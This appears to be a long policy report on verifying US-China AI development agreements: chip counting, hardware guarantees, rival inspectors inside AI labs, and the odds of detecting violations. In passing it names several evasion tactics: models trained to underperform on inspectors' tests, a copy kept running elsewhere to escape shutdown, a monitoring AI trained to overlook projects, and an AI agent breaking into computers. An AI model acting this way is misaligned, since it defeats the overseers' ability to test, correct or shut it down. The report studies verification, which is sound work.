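In the sensor layer, the host keeps accounts of everything its chips have done, and power meters show roughly how much computing took place. If the accounts cover nearly all of that computing, too little is left over for a forbidden run. But the accounts might be false, so the two sides repeat some of the declared work on a small group of computers that both guard.

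Suppose the host divides its declared work into 10,000 pieces and falsifies 300 of them. If the rivals repeat 100 pieces chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is false. Repeating 1% of the work of 50,000 chips would need only about 500 chips of the same speed. The calculation assumes that honest work gives the same result when repeated, which is difficult to guarantee because large AI computations can vary slightly from run to run. The host might also prepare false pieces that pass this check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting them as an unsolved research problem.

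The six layers are described as "largely independent". If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would catch it 98% of the time. Some of them share weaknesses, though. The network taps and the sensors rely on jointly guarded computers, so a host that corrupted those computers could defeat both. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence gathering depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If the layers in each of these groups always failed together, there would in effect be three layers, and the chance of detection would fall to 88%. That would still be a strong deterrent, but the 50% figure is only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one for any layer.

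Many of the devices Baker and colleagues describe did not exist when they wrote, and they expect hosts to be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers based on people could start much sooner but are the hardest to assess, since a government can choose loyal staff for a secret project and tell them what to say.

### Counting chips instead of waiting for better ones

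Scher and Thiergart's central argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is that inspectors can ask for more access if the verification technology is not ready. They expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research, but inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras immediately. Chips might one day report their own location, but until then a person can go and check whether they are there.

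Inspectors would track advanced chips rather than search for secret data centres. Few factories make these chips, so counting them there would be manageable. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and a state could also split a training run among many small ones.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions, because text takes little data to send, but it would be poorly suited to joining a large training run, where groups of chips must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights.

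Corrections to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about four and a half hours, so the group could send them only about 540 times in 100 days, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges. By contrast, sending users 10,000 words of text a second would take up less than 1% of the same connection.

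An inspector can check this limit by looking at cables and network equipment, without seeing the model or its code. The limit would become less effective if engineers learned to train models with fewer or smaller exchanges of data, and Scher and Thiergart expect progress of that kind.

Giving inspectors more access does the host little harm when they only count chips or trace cables, but the harm grows when they want to know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a well-resourced state tried to disguise the training. The readings might be good enough if inspectors could look at the host's code for a while and learn what each kind of work normally looks like, but a host might refuse because its code is one of the things it most wants to keep secret. Physical access can therefore replace immature technology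 for finding and counting chips, but it is a less convincing replacement for devices designed to keep inspectors away from the host's secrets.

### Inspectors in the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, relies on physical access from the start. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

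At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips and would try to determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more uses and require fewer visits. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would enforce the limits on research by interviewing scientists and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence.

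A technical body would coordinate the verification, but the draft also supports separate American and Chinese checks on compliance. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and want each to be able to check for itself. The arrangement somewhat resembles that of Euratom's members, who accepted the IAEA alongside their own inspectors.

Its low limits protect against small violations, but small violations are easier to hide. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A state could reach that limit in 100 days with about 290 chips, costing about $9 million, and could spread them over nineteen sites, each small enough to avoid monitoring. This assumes that dividing the work loses no efficiency, which favours the cheating state. A run at the 10²⁶ limit from the earlier example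 would take a hundred times as many chips, and inspectors and satellites would have a much better chance of finding them.

Better algorithms would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, about 32 chips could do the work of the 290. This is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as hardware, although restricting research would lead inspectors to question scientists as well as count machines. The 2026 proposals to station rival inspectors inside AI companies go further in the same direction.

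### A chip as the third party

Petrie and colleagues want to build the trusted third party into the hardware, using a design they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds an AI chip and a second, simpler processor, which has access to all the data and instructions that go in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign its reports. The owners could also set it to disable the AI chip permanently.

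Many such devices could combine their reports into one statement, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train. The inspecting state would receive that statement and nothing else about the model. The devices could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden runs.

The second processor would need regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and would stop the chip if it missed one. In one version, several major states would have to approve any change to the rules, which would protect each state from rules written by the others. But if the same states also had to approve routine updates, any one could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues offer a milder version that only verifies and leaves enforcement to governments.

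The chips would need extensive inspection before they could replace inspectors. Experts from each side would first review the design together and question every choice that looked suspicious. They would then choose finished devices and take them apart to check that they matched the design. Factories would need monitoring too, because a state that makes its own chips could produce some without the second processor. Early versions might depend on ordinary locks, seals and cameras, which people would have to install and check. Petrie and colleagues also list on-site inspections among the methods that could compensate for the devices' limits.

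Even if the hardware worked perfectly, a chip could record that a model searched a computer system for weaknesses, but it could not show whether the owner meant to repair them or exploit them.

Petrie and colleagues also developed a simple model to estimate how good verification has to be. In the model, an agreement could be stable if cheating gave a state no more than a 75% chance of winning the race. The states would have to see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in developing AI without coordination, and to value victory at no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power.

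A short calculation gives much the same result. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. A state that cheats can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so it gains almost nothing. If faster detection cut its chance of winning to 60%, it could expect only 0.81 and would do better to comply. On this reasoning, inspectors can miss some violations but have to catch serious ones before the cheat builds a decisive lead. The result depends on how much governments value winning and losing, and a government that feared defeat more than catastrophe would reach a different answer.

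### What engineers still have to build

Estimates of how long this would take vary with the device. Harack and colleagues think hardware placed outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chip would take several years, because manufacturers would have to add them to a new generation of chips and then replace the old one. Scher and Thiergart believe one version of the flexHEG could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years, but Petrie and colleagues warn that a very secure version could take several years.

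These estimates mainly cover engineering time. Agreeing that a device can be trusted may take longer than building it. The X-ray system at Votkinsk took about 21 months to start operating, even though the technology was familiar.

Confidential computing is the most advanced component, because Nvidia already sells chips that include it. Most of the other components still needed research in 2025. Baker and colleagues' list includes suitable network taps and sensors, enclosures that reveal tampering, small computing centres that two rivals can guard together, and a way to check a finished chip against its published design. They also want programmers to show that a record of network traffic can prove that a group of chips did the declared work and nothing else.

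*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a traffic-recording device, which belongs to the network part of this agenda. As the title indicates, the design is meant to avoid needing a processor that both rivals trust, which would remove one of the harder problems in the Oxford scheme.

Baker and colleagues recommend trial programmes with companies and government institutes, followed by contests in which skilled teams try to defeat the equipment. These contests would be more informative than another exercise between cooperative partners, because an AI agreement would need equipment that could withstand an opponent with a state's money and engineers.

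## National inspectors inside AI companies: proposals and diplomacy in 2026

Most of the equipment needed to check an AI agreement without exposing the host's secrets does not exist yet. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China need not wait for it. Each country could let the other's inspectors see almost everything inside its leading AI companies. The researchers call this whole-lab inspection and credit the idea to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the American research organisation where they both work. They published the proposal in the newsletter AI Frontiers on 5 August.

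Eight days earlier, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Sceptics objected that China could cheat, because the devices meant to check its computing without revealing its secrets could not yet withstand a government determined to defeat them. Choussat and Khoja propose to solve this problem by dropping the requirement to protect secrets.

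### What the inspectors would see

The inspectors would work on site alongside the company's staff, question them and examine the hardware. They could also read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. An inspector would see about as much as the company's head of information security but could not start, stop or change anything.

Choussat and Khoja think this would be easy to arrange because AI companies already monitor themselves closely. They write that most of these companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of every experiment. A company would only have to let the inspectors read what it already stores.

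Inspectors would struggle to read all the records themselves. If a company's 5,000 employees each wrote 200 messages a day, reading all one million would take 500 inspectors, each reading 2,000. Choussat and Khoja would therefore let inspectors search the records with AI, using either the company's own systems or outside ones that the inspectors trust. If the AI wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, 20 inspectors would each have a manageable 50 false alarms a day to check.

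But the two sides would have to agree on whose AI to use. The host could train its own model to overlook certain projects, and a model supplied by the inspecting state could store what it read. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with their instruments, and a large AI model is much harder to examine than a neutron counter. Employees with something to hide could also stop writing about it on the company's systems. Hiding the thousands of chips that a large training run needs would be harder, so the inspectors' physical access might matter more than access to the messages.

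Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspectors had much narrower access than the proposed inspectors at AI companies would have. They counted warheads under covers and monitored a missile factory from its gates, and no treaty let them read the designers' correspondence. The precedent shows that rivals can tolerate each other's inspectors, but it doesn't show that they would accept this much access.

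### Rules about research

Most earlier proposals would limit how much computation a company may use. Inspectors inside the company could also check what kind of research it does. Choussat and Khoja mainly want to prevent AI systems from designing ever better successors faster than people can supervise the process. They would also let governments restrict post-training, the later stage of training that gives a model particular skills. A company might be allowed to train models for medicine or safety, for example, but not for better coding.

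| Rule | What the inspectors would examine | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems may not do AI research on their own | The largest computing jobs, how long AI agents work unattended and how much computing the company uses internally | Have an employee approve each step without really reviewing it |
| Post-training may not improve certain abilities | The model's abilities before and after, and the training data | Train the model to do badly on the inspectors' tests |
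| A data centre may only run finished models | Its hardware and connections | Reconnect the machines after the inspectors leave |
| People must be able to shut the AI down | The shutdown controls | Keep a copy running elsewhere |

The first two rules depend heavily on judgment. An engineer who approves 500 of an AI system's suggestions in a day is formally in charge of the research, but the system is doing most of it. A Chinese inspector might call this autonomous research, while the American company calls it ordinary programming. The United States and Russia never settled a simpler disagreement about when a converted bomber stopped being a nuclear weapon, even though both could examine the bomber.

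### Chips that no company declares

Inspectors inside known companies would not see a secret project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for one by counting chips. The leading chip manufacturers would hand over their production and sales records, and inspectors would compare the total with the number of chips in declared data centres. They would also check satellite images and electricity use.

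The count would have to be very accurate. If factories have made 10 million suitable chips and the records are right to within 1%, as many as 100,000 chips could be missing without anyone noticing. At the speed assumed earlier, 29,000 chips can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so the missing chips would be enough for three such runs. With cooling, 29,000 chips might draw about 40 megawatts, which could attract attention at a single site but would be less noticeable if the state divided the chips among ten sites.

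Some of the records would also come from manufacturers under the host's control. China is building its own chip industry, and inspectors could hardly accept a Chinese factory's figures without visiting it. Choussat and Khoja's case is stronger for chips that depend on foreign suppliers, because inspectors can check the host's records against the suppliers'.

Military sites are even harder to inspect. When *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, readers objected that classified sites would be closed to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. A defender replied that a rival only had to know where the chips were. The defender added that a government's refusal to open a site would justify pressure or even sabotage, as with uranium enrichment plants that are closed to inspectors.

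That comparison works only if the agreement obliges governments to open their military sites. If it exempts them, as Euratom exempted material for defence, a state can lawfully refuse entry, and the refusal proves nothing. If it includes them, both armed forces have to admit the rival's inspectors to their most secret computers. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a state could also respond to a refusal by cutting off chip supplies or damaging the other side's training runs, for instance by poisoning the data. They present this as a way to slow AI development even without inspections, but the risk of sabotage also gives a host good reason to distrust inspectors, who would learn how its training systems work and where they are vulnerable.

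### Would inspectors take more than spies already do?

Whole-lab inspection would officially open each country's AI companies to the other. Choussat and Khoja claim this would change little, because the companies' secrets already leak. Employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs in internal chat rooms. A foreign government can bribe or threaten staff, break into networks or tamper with hardware before it arrives. They argue that even a company that tightened its security could not keep out a determined state for long.

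Some evidence supports this. By May 2026 the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But the accusation does not show that those entities got everything they wanted. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported in October that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the United States was still ahead in AI, though China was close enough to believe it could catch up. If secrets flowed as freely as Choussat and Khoja suggest, the remaining American lead would have to come mainly from better chips. That is possible, but a country short of chips would gain the most from learning how to use them efficiently.

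Inspectors could also learn things that spies would miss. A hacker who steals part of a program may not know whether it is complete, current or any good, but an inspector could ask the person who wrote it. If a company tests 200 ideas at $500,000 each and ten of them work, it has spent $100 million to find those ten. A rival that knew which ones worked could reproduce them for $5 million. The list would fit on a single page, so an inspector could remember it without copying a file or breaking a rule.

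Finished models would be easier to protect. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, far too much for anyone to memorise. The weights are also not among the records that Choussat and Khoja say inspectors would read. The company could also make inspectors use its own terminals in a room without phones, because read-only access stops them from altering records but not from photographing them.

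During a slowdown, many of these secrets would lose some of their value, because neither country could use them to build a more powerful model. They would regain that value if the agreement collapsed. When New START broke down, the United States could revoke Russian inspectors' visas and stop sending data, but an AI company could not take back what a rival's engineers had already read. A government could even join the agreement, learn from the other side for a year and then leave.

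Choussat and Khoja are probably right that spies can already find out simple facts, such as roughly how large a company's next model will be. Their claim is much less convincing for practical knowledge of what works and what fails. The country that is ahead would have more of this knowledge to lose and would be harder to persuade.

### Objections from companies and security services

A company's internal messages cover its customers' business, legal advice and the private affairs of its staff. Some of its customers may be armed forces or intelligence agencies. The company would want to exclude all this from inspection, but it could then hide forbidden work in any category it excluded. Somebody would have to decide which messages qualified for exclusion, and neither side would want the other to do it.

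Security services would worry about the staff as well as the records. Choussat and Khoja themselves warn that foreign governments can bribe or coerce employees. Whole-lab inspection would put a rival's officials in the same building as those employees and allow the officials to question them. The Soviet government limited this risk at Votkinsk by escorting the Americans whenever they went out. An escort at every interview would reassure the host but discourage employees from reporting a violation.

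The proposal also conflicts with current American policy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the Trump administration on AI talks with China, said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Since the US government will not let Chinese companies rent its best chips, it is unlikely to let Chinese officials read American companies' code.

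An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, goes further and argues that software is a better inspector than a person, because a person remembers what he sees, while both sides can check that a program stores and sends only what the task requires. The article cites a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic of how several organisations could inspect code together and then run it on private data without revealing the data to one another.

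These partners, however, were cooperating, and none was trying to cheat. Between rivals, the program would also have to run on a machine that both trusted, and nobody has yet built a mutually verified data centre that could withstand a hostile state. For now, a government checking a rival's research would have to use either human inspectors, who would remember more than they should, or machines it could not fully trust.

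### Paying the inspectors and updating the rules

Whole-lab inspectors would need to understand the research they were watching, and people who understand it can earn far more than IAEA inspectors, who make at most about $130,000 a year. Choussat and Khoja do not discuss pay. Hiring 200 inspectors at $1 million each would cost a government $200 million a year, not much more than the American agency expected to spend on the INF Treaty, before adjusting for inflation. Governments could afford this, though they might struggle to justify paying an inspector several times what they pay a minister.

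It would be harder to control where the inspectors worked afterwards. If the United States and China borrowed engineers from their AI companies, as ABACC borrows inspectors from the nuclear sector, those engineers would return to competitors of the companies they had inspected. A five-year ban on such work would remove much of the temptation, but an engineer who earned $130,000 a year instead of $1 million would lose $4.35 million over that time. The government would have to compensate engineers for the loss or hire people the companies did not want.

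The rules would also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make a limit on computation three times looser each year. At that rate, after six months the limit would allow a model that would have needed 1.7 times the permitted computation on the day the governments signed. After 21 months, the time the X-ray system at Votkinsk took to start working, the limit would be almost seven times looser.

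Daley points to another way around a limit on training. Some models gain new abilities without further training when they use more computation to answer a question, and a rule that counted only training would not cover this. Inspectors inside a company would have an advantage over a fixed instrument because they would notice when its engineers changed their methods. But they could not write a new rule, and if the two governments had to agree on every change to the rules, either could block one that did not suit it. The governments could agree in advance to lower the limit each year, but only if they also agreed on how fast the technology was improving.

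### A warning instead of a slowdown

Daley, who works on AI at Western University in Canada, considers a more modest agreement. The United States and China would continue to develop AI but declare every training run above a certain size before it began. A technical secretariat controlled by both governments would compare narrow records of chip use with chip inventories, and could ask for managed access if something looked wrong. This would give each side warning of what the other was building without limiting what either could build.

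The access needed to obtain even a warning can create too great a security risk. Daley cites political scientists' research on why arms control is rare, which found that the access one state needs to check another often reveals weaknesses the inspecting state could exploit in a war. The danger is greatest where lawful and forbidden activities take place side by side, as in a biotechnology plant that can make vaccines or weapons. A large computing centre is easier to see than such a plant, but it may serve scientists, paying customers and the armed forces at the same time.

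He also warns that better monitoring allows better spying. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable its hardware is, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. AI makes this analysis easier, and the inspecting state can keep the reports until it has better tools to analyze them.

His remaining warning is about domestic politics. No measurement can determine how much uncertainty a government should accept, so opponents of an agreement can always find a possible method of cheating and demand a higher standard. In the nuclear test ban debate, they argued that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that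 suited it. The dispute over whether to have three or seven inspections was political in the same way.

These problems can make each other worse. Suppose the United States asks China for hourly records of chip use, and China offers monthly totals because hourly figures would reveal its experiments. American senators then object that a monthly total could hide a ten-day training run, and demand even more detailed records. China now has more reason to suspect espionage and offers less. Daley thinks stronger monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement less likely.

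Daley does not show how strong this effect is, and the INF Treaty's intrusive inspections suggest that governments can stop it when they want an agreement. He accepts that verification cannot give countries an interest in restraint if they have none. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

To limit the damage, Daley wants the host to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A computer system might record this, but no one can audit an inspector's memory, so whole-lab inspection would almost inevitably fail to meet this requirement. He also proposes that experts from both countries test possible ways of cheating before negotiators commit to a position. In nuclear arms control, an international group of scientists spent two decades preparing methods that later went into the comprehensive test ban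 treaty. An AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles.

### What researchers in both countries might prepare

Some of this work has started outside government. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* draws on past cooperation between the United States and China to consider what the two countries could do together on verification and where the limits lie. Shih, Song and colleagues also want governments to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "we trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations" rather than "our AI is safe".

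The paper describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. These terms seem to correspond roughly to checks by people, cryptographic proofs and equipment in chips or data centres. If so, the paper would combine methods that Choussat and Khoja treat as alternatives, at least in the short term. Shih and colleagues are also more cautious about timing. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. They want the two countries to do this research in a way that both trust.

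In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong supports verification but prefers technical methods to inspectors. The methods are records that reveal tampering, tests outsiders can repeat, and cryptography that proves an event took place without disclosing a model's weights or data. This would protect Chinese companies as well as American ones, but cryptographic proofs cannot yet cover a large training run.

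Panda and his co-author James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, warn AI researchers against mixing the IAEA's checks on a country's civil nuclear programme with arms control, in which states check each other's promises. Whole-lab inspection would combine the two awkwardly, since a rival's officials would be inspecting private companies that had promised nothing to a foreign government. The host country would first need laws requiring its companies to admit the inspectors.

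Panda and McKeon also advise against planning for the worst case. This partly supports Choussat and Khoja, who complain that sceptics reject any scheme a government might defeat, for example by using lasers to alter data inside a chip. An inspection system can be useful without stopping every possible trick. But Panda and McKeon stress that exact definitions and procedures, though tedious, are essential, and whole-lab inspection still lacks them. They recommend starting technical work even while a political agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, similarly recommends that Washington use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

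### What the two governments have agreed

Those talks began with a May 2026 summit in Beijing, where Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that rivalry over chips, talent and military uses left any such talks vulnerable to suspicion about intentions, access and verification.

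The first session took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month, the American government announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance of AI but wanted the United Nations to have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

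An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely use would be to report an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree on when to pass a report on. The receiving government would have no way to check whether the report was complete. McGuire thought even these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

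On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods in the next round, both for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods helps prepare for inspection, because inspectors need agreed tests. But a company can describe its tests to a rival without letting the rival run them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

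Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in more general terms that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reported that neither government had put the military promise in a written statement, and by 28 November neither had explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

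A promise that a human will decide whether a weapon fires would be difficult to inspect. Inspectors could check that there was a button for an officer to press, and perhaps that the weapon would not fire without it. But they would learn little about whether the officer had weighed the machine's recommendation or approved it automatically, because the officer presses the same button either way.

The terms that the two governments have announced give neither side a right to inspect the other's AI companies, data centres or armed forces. The governments have also not agreed on any limit on AI development that inspectors could check. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

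## Can rival inspectors replace a neutral auditor and cryptographic proof?

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit that inspectors could check, so this section compares the three methods using a hypothetical agreement. Two rivals promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each declares 40 data centres with 20,000 AI chips apiece. Each may inspect 18 of the other's sites a year, never the same one twice. The figure of 18 inspections comes from New START. The other figures, including the chances of detection below, are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

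At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run at the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so one data centre could finish it in 145 days. The 40 sites provide 292 million chip-days a year, so a run just over the limit would use only about 1% of the host's declared annual computing.

### Eighteen visits to forty sites

If the host trains the forbidden model at one site and the inspectors choose sites at random, they have an 18 in 40 chance, or 45%, of visiting it that year. If a visit exposes the violation only half the time, the chance of detection is 0.45 × 0.5, or 22.5%.

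If three sites hide violations, the chance that all three are among the 22 sites the inspectors leave out is 22/40 × 21/39 × 20/38, or 15.6%. The inspectors therefore reach at least one violating site 84% of the time, and they may reach two or three, which gives them more chances to notice something.

| Violating sites visited | Chance of this | Chance that every visit misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6% | 100% |
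| 1 | 42.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 25% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives the host a 46% chance of escaping, so the chance of detection is 54%. In general, if v of N sites hide a violation and inspectors visit n sites, the chance that they visit exactly k of the violating ones is

P(k) = C(v, k) × C(N − v, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If each of those k visits exposes the violation with probability e, the chance of detection is

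1 − Σ P(k) × (1 − e)ᵏ

with the sum running over every possible k.

The 54% applies to three violations, each as visible as the single one. A host that divided one run among three sites would leave less to find at each. If a visit then had a one in six chance of exposing the run, the chance of detection would be 21%, so the host would gain very little by dividing it.

The calculation also assumes that the evidence lasts all year. A run at one site takes 145 days, and the inspectors make only about seven visits in that time. If the evidence disappears when the run ends, the chance of detection falls to 7/40 × 0.5, or about 9%. The host therefore has to keep its operating records, and the inspectors need a way to tell whether anyone has rewritten them.

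Doubling the visits from 18 to 36 would raise the chance of catching the violation from 22.5% to 45%, but so would keeping 18 visits and making sure inspectors never missed a violation at a site they visited. If they still missed half the time, even visiting every site would give only a 50% chance of catching the single violation. Governments that argue about the number of inspections, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, may be neglecting how much inspectors can see at each site.

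Continuous monitoring covers every declared site. If permanent equipment has a 1% chance of detecting the run on any given day, the chance of detection over 145 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁵, or 77%. This holds only if the daily chances are independent, and a host that has learned to fool the equipment can fool it every day. If the equipment at each site raised one false alarm every 1,000 days, the 40 sites would produce about 15 a year, and checking them would take up most of the 18 visits. Stationing 30 inspectors at each site, as at Votkinsk, would take 1,200 on each side.

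None of this would detect a run at an undeclared forty-first site. If half of all violations took place at such sites, the overall chance that the 18 visits would detect a violation would fall from 22.5% to about 11%.

A neutral auditor that made the same 18 visits would have the same chance of detecting a violation, because that chance does not depend on an inspector's nationality. It would do better only if it could enter more places or noticed more inside them. Cryptographic proofs, if they were practical for large runs, would detect different violations.

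| Violation | Rival's 18 visits | Auditor's 18 visits | A proof for every declared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host hides a run at one declared site | 22.5% | 22.5%, with equal skill and access | 0%, because nobody asks for a proof of it |
| The host understates the size of a declared run | Depends on the records | Depends on the records | Almost 100% |
| The host trains at an undeclared site | 0% | 0% | 0% |

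### What states have chosen

States have usually preferred their own inspectors in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their 95% figure for these treaties on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% of the mechanisms used inspectors from an institution, about ten times the bilateral rate.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, gives the counts behind these percentages, although it attributes the 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements. The parties used their own inspectors in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. Of the multilateral mechanisms, 53% also relied on the parties, 26% on a body that the treaty created and 21% on an existing outside body. Mutual inspection is therefore the most common choice even among larger groups of states.

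Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a multilateral AI treaty would nevertheless need its own inspectorate, mainly because mutual inspection becomes unmanageable as more states join. Two states need two inspection teams, one for each direction. Ten states all inspecting one another would need 90. If each state kept the right to visit every other 18 times a year, each host would receive 162 visits, or about four at each of its 40 data centres.

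These figures show what governments agreed to, not whether inspectors caught violations or either side kept its promises. The 99 mechanisms also average about three per treaty, so a single pair of governments can appear in the data several times. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which keeps the database, treats the choice of inspector as one of four influences on whether a treaty deters cheating, along with the number of inspection mechanisms, the depth of access, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

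### Getting in and finding the facts

A neutral auditor has to gain access, establish the facts, give a verdict and convince outsiders. Neither a neutral agency nor a rival state can force its way into a country, but both can put pressure on a host that refuses access. A rival can close its own sites in return, while an agency can report the refusal to its other members.

An agency seems more likely than rival inspectors to have the right to search widely. Chennery and colleagues find that institutional inspectors get broader access to areas, while the parties' own inspectors concentrate on particular items. Institutions account for only 21% of all the mechanisms in the data but nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which follow a specific suspicion. In the invented agreement, rival inspectors might be allowed to examine a declared rack of chips in detail but not to enter the warehouse next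 door.

However, a right to challenge is useful only if states are willing to use it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that formal challenges go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose automatic inspections when monitoring detects unusual computing, so that no state has to make an accusation. For declared sites, the 18 annual visits solve the same problem more simply, because the inspecting state does not have to give a reason for a visit.

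The IAEA establishes facts by comparing what a state reports with the findings of the agency's inspectors and with other information, such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other states. Krawec (2026) considers this comparison essential to the agency's work. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, she examined 24 of the agency's tools to see which could apply to AI. She thinks researchers could soon build a public database of AI announcements, patents and hardware shipments, because they would not need permission. She rates detailed hardware inventories as much less feasible, because they would require a central body that could compel companies to provide them.

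Two rivals could probably manage inventories without a neutral auditor. Under New START, the American and Russian governments exchanged lists of missiles directly. For an AI agreement, each government would need a law requiring its own companies to report their hardware, and could then pass those reports to the other. A rival can also compare the lists with secret intelligence that it might never share with an international agency. It has a strong motive to look for discrepancies, so its inspectors could match a neutral auditor on this task if they had the same access and skills.

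### A commission that could not agree

Giving a verdict is harder for rival inspectors, as the Korean armistice of July 1953 shows. The armistice barred both sides from bringing in reinforcements but let them replace worn-out weapons piece for piece. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was responsible for checking compliance. The UN Command, which led the forces defending South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted a country as neutral if its combat forces had not taken part in the war, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

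*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how little the NNSC's inspectors could see. The commission had fixed teams at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, each with officers from both pairs of countries. In the North, the teams had to give two hours' notice and could not examine original documents. At one railway station they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean reports exactly. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, thought they needed at least a hundred inspection points on each side instead of five. North Korea could bring in weapons away from the five ports, much as a state could train a model at an undeclared data centre.

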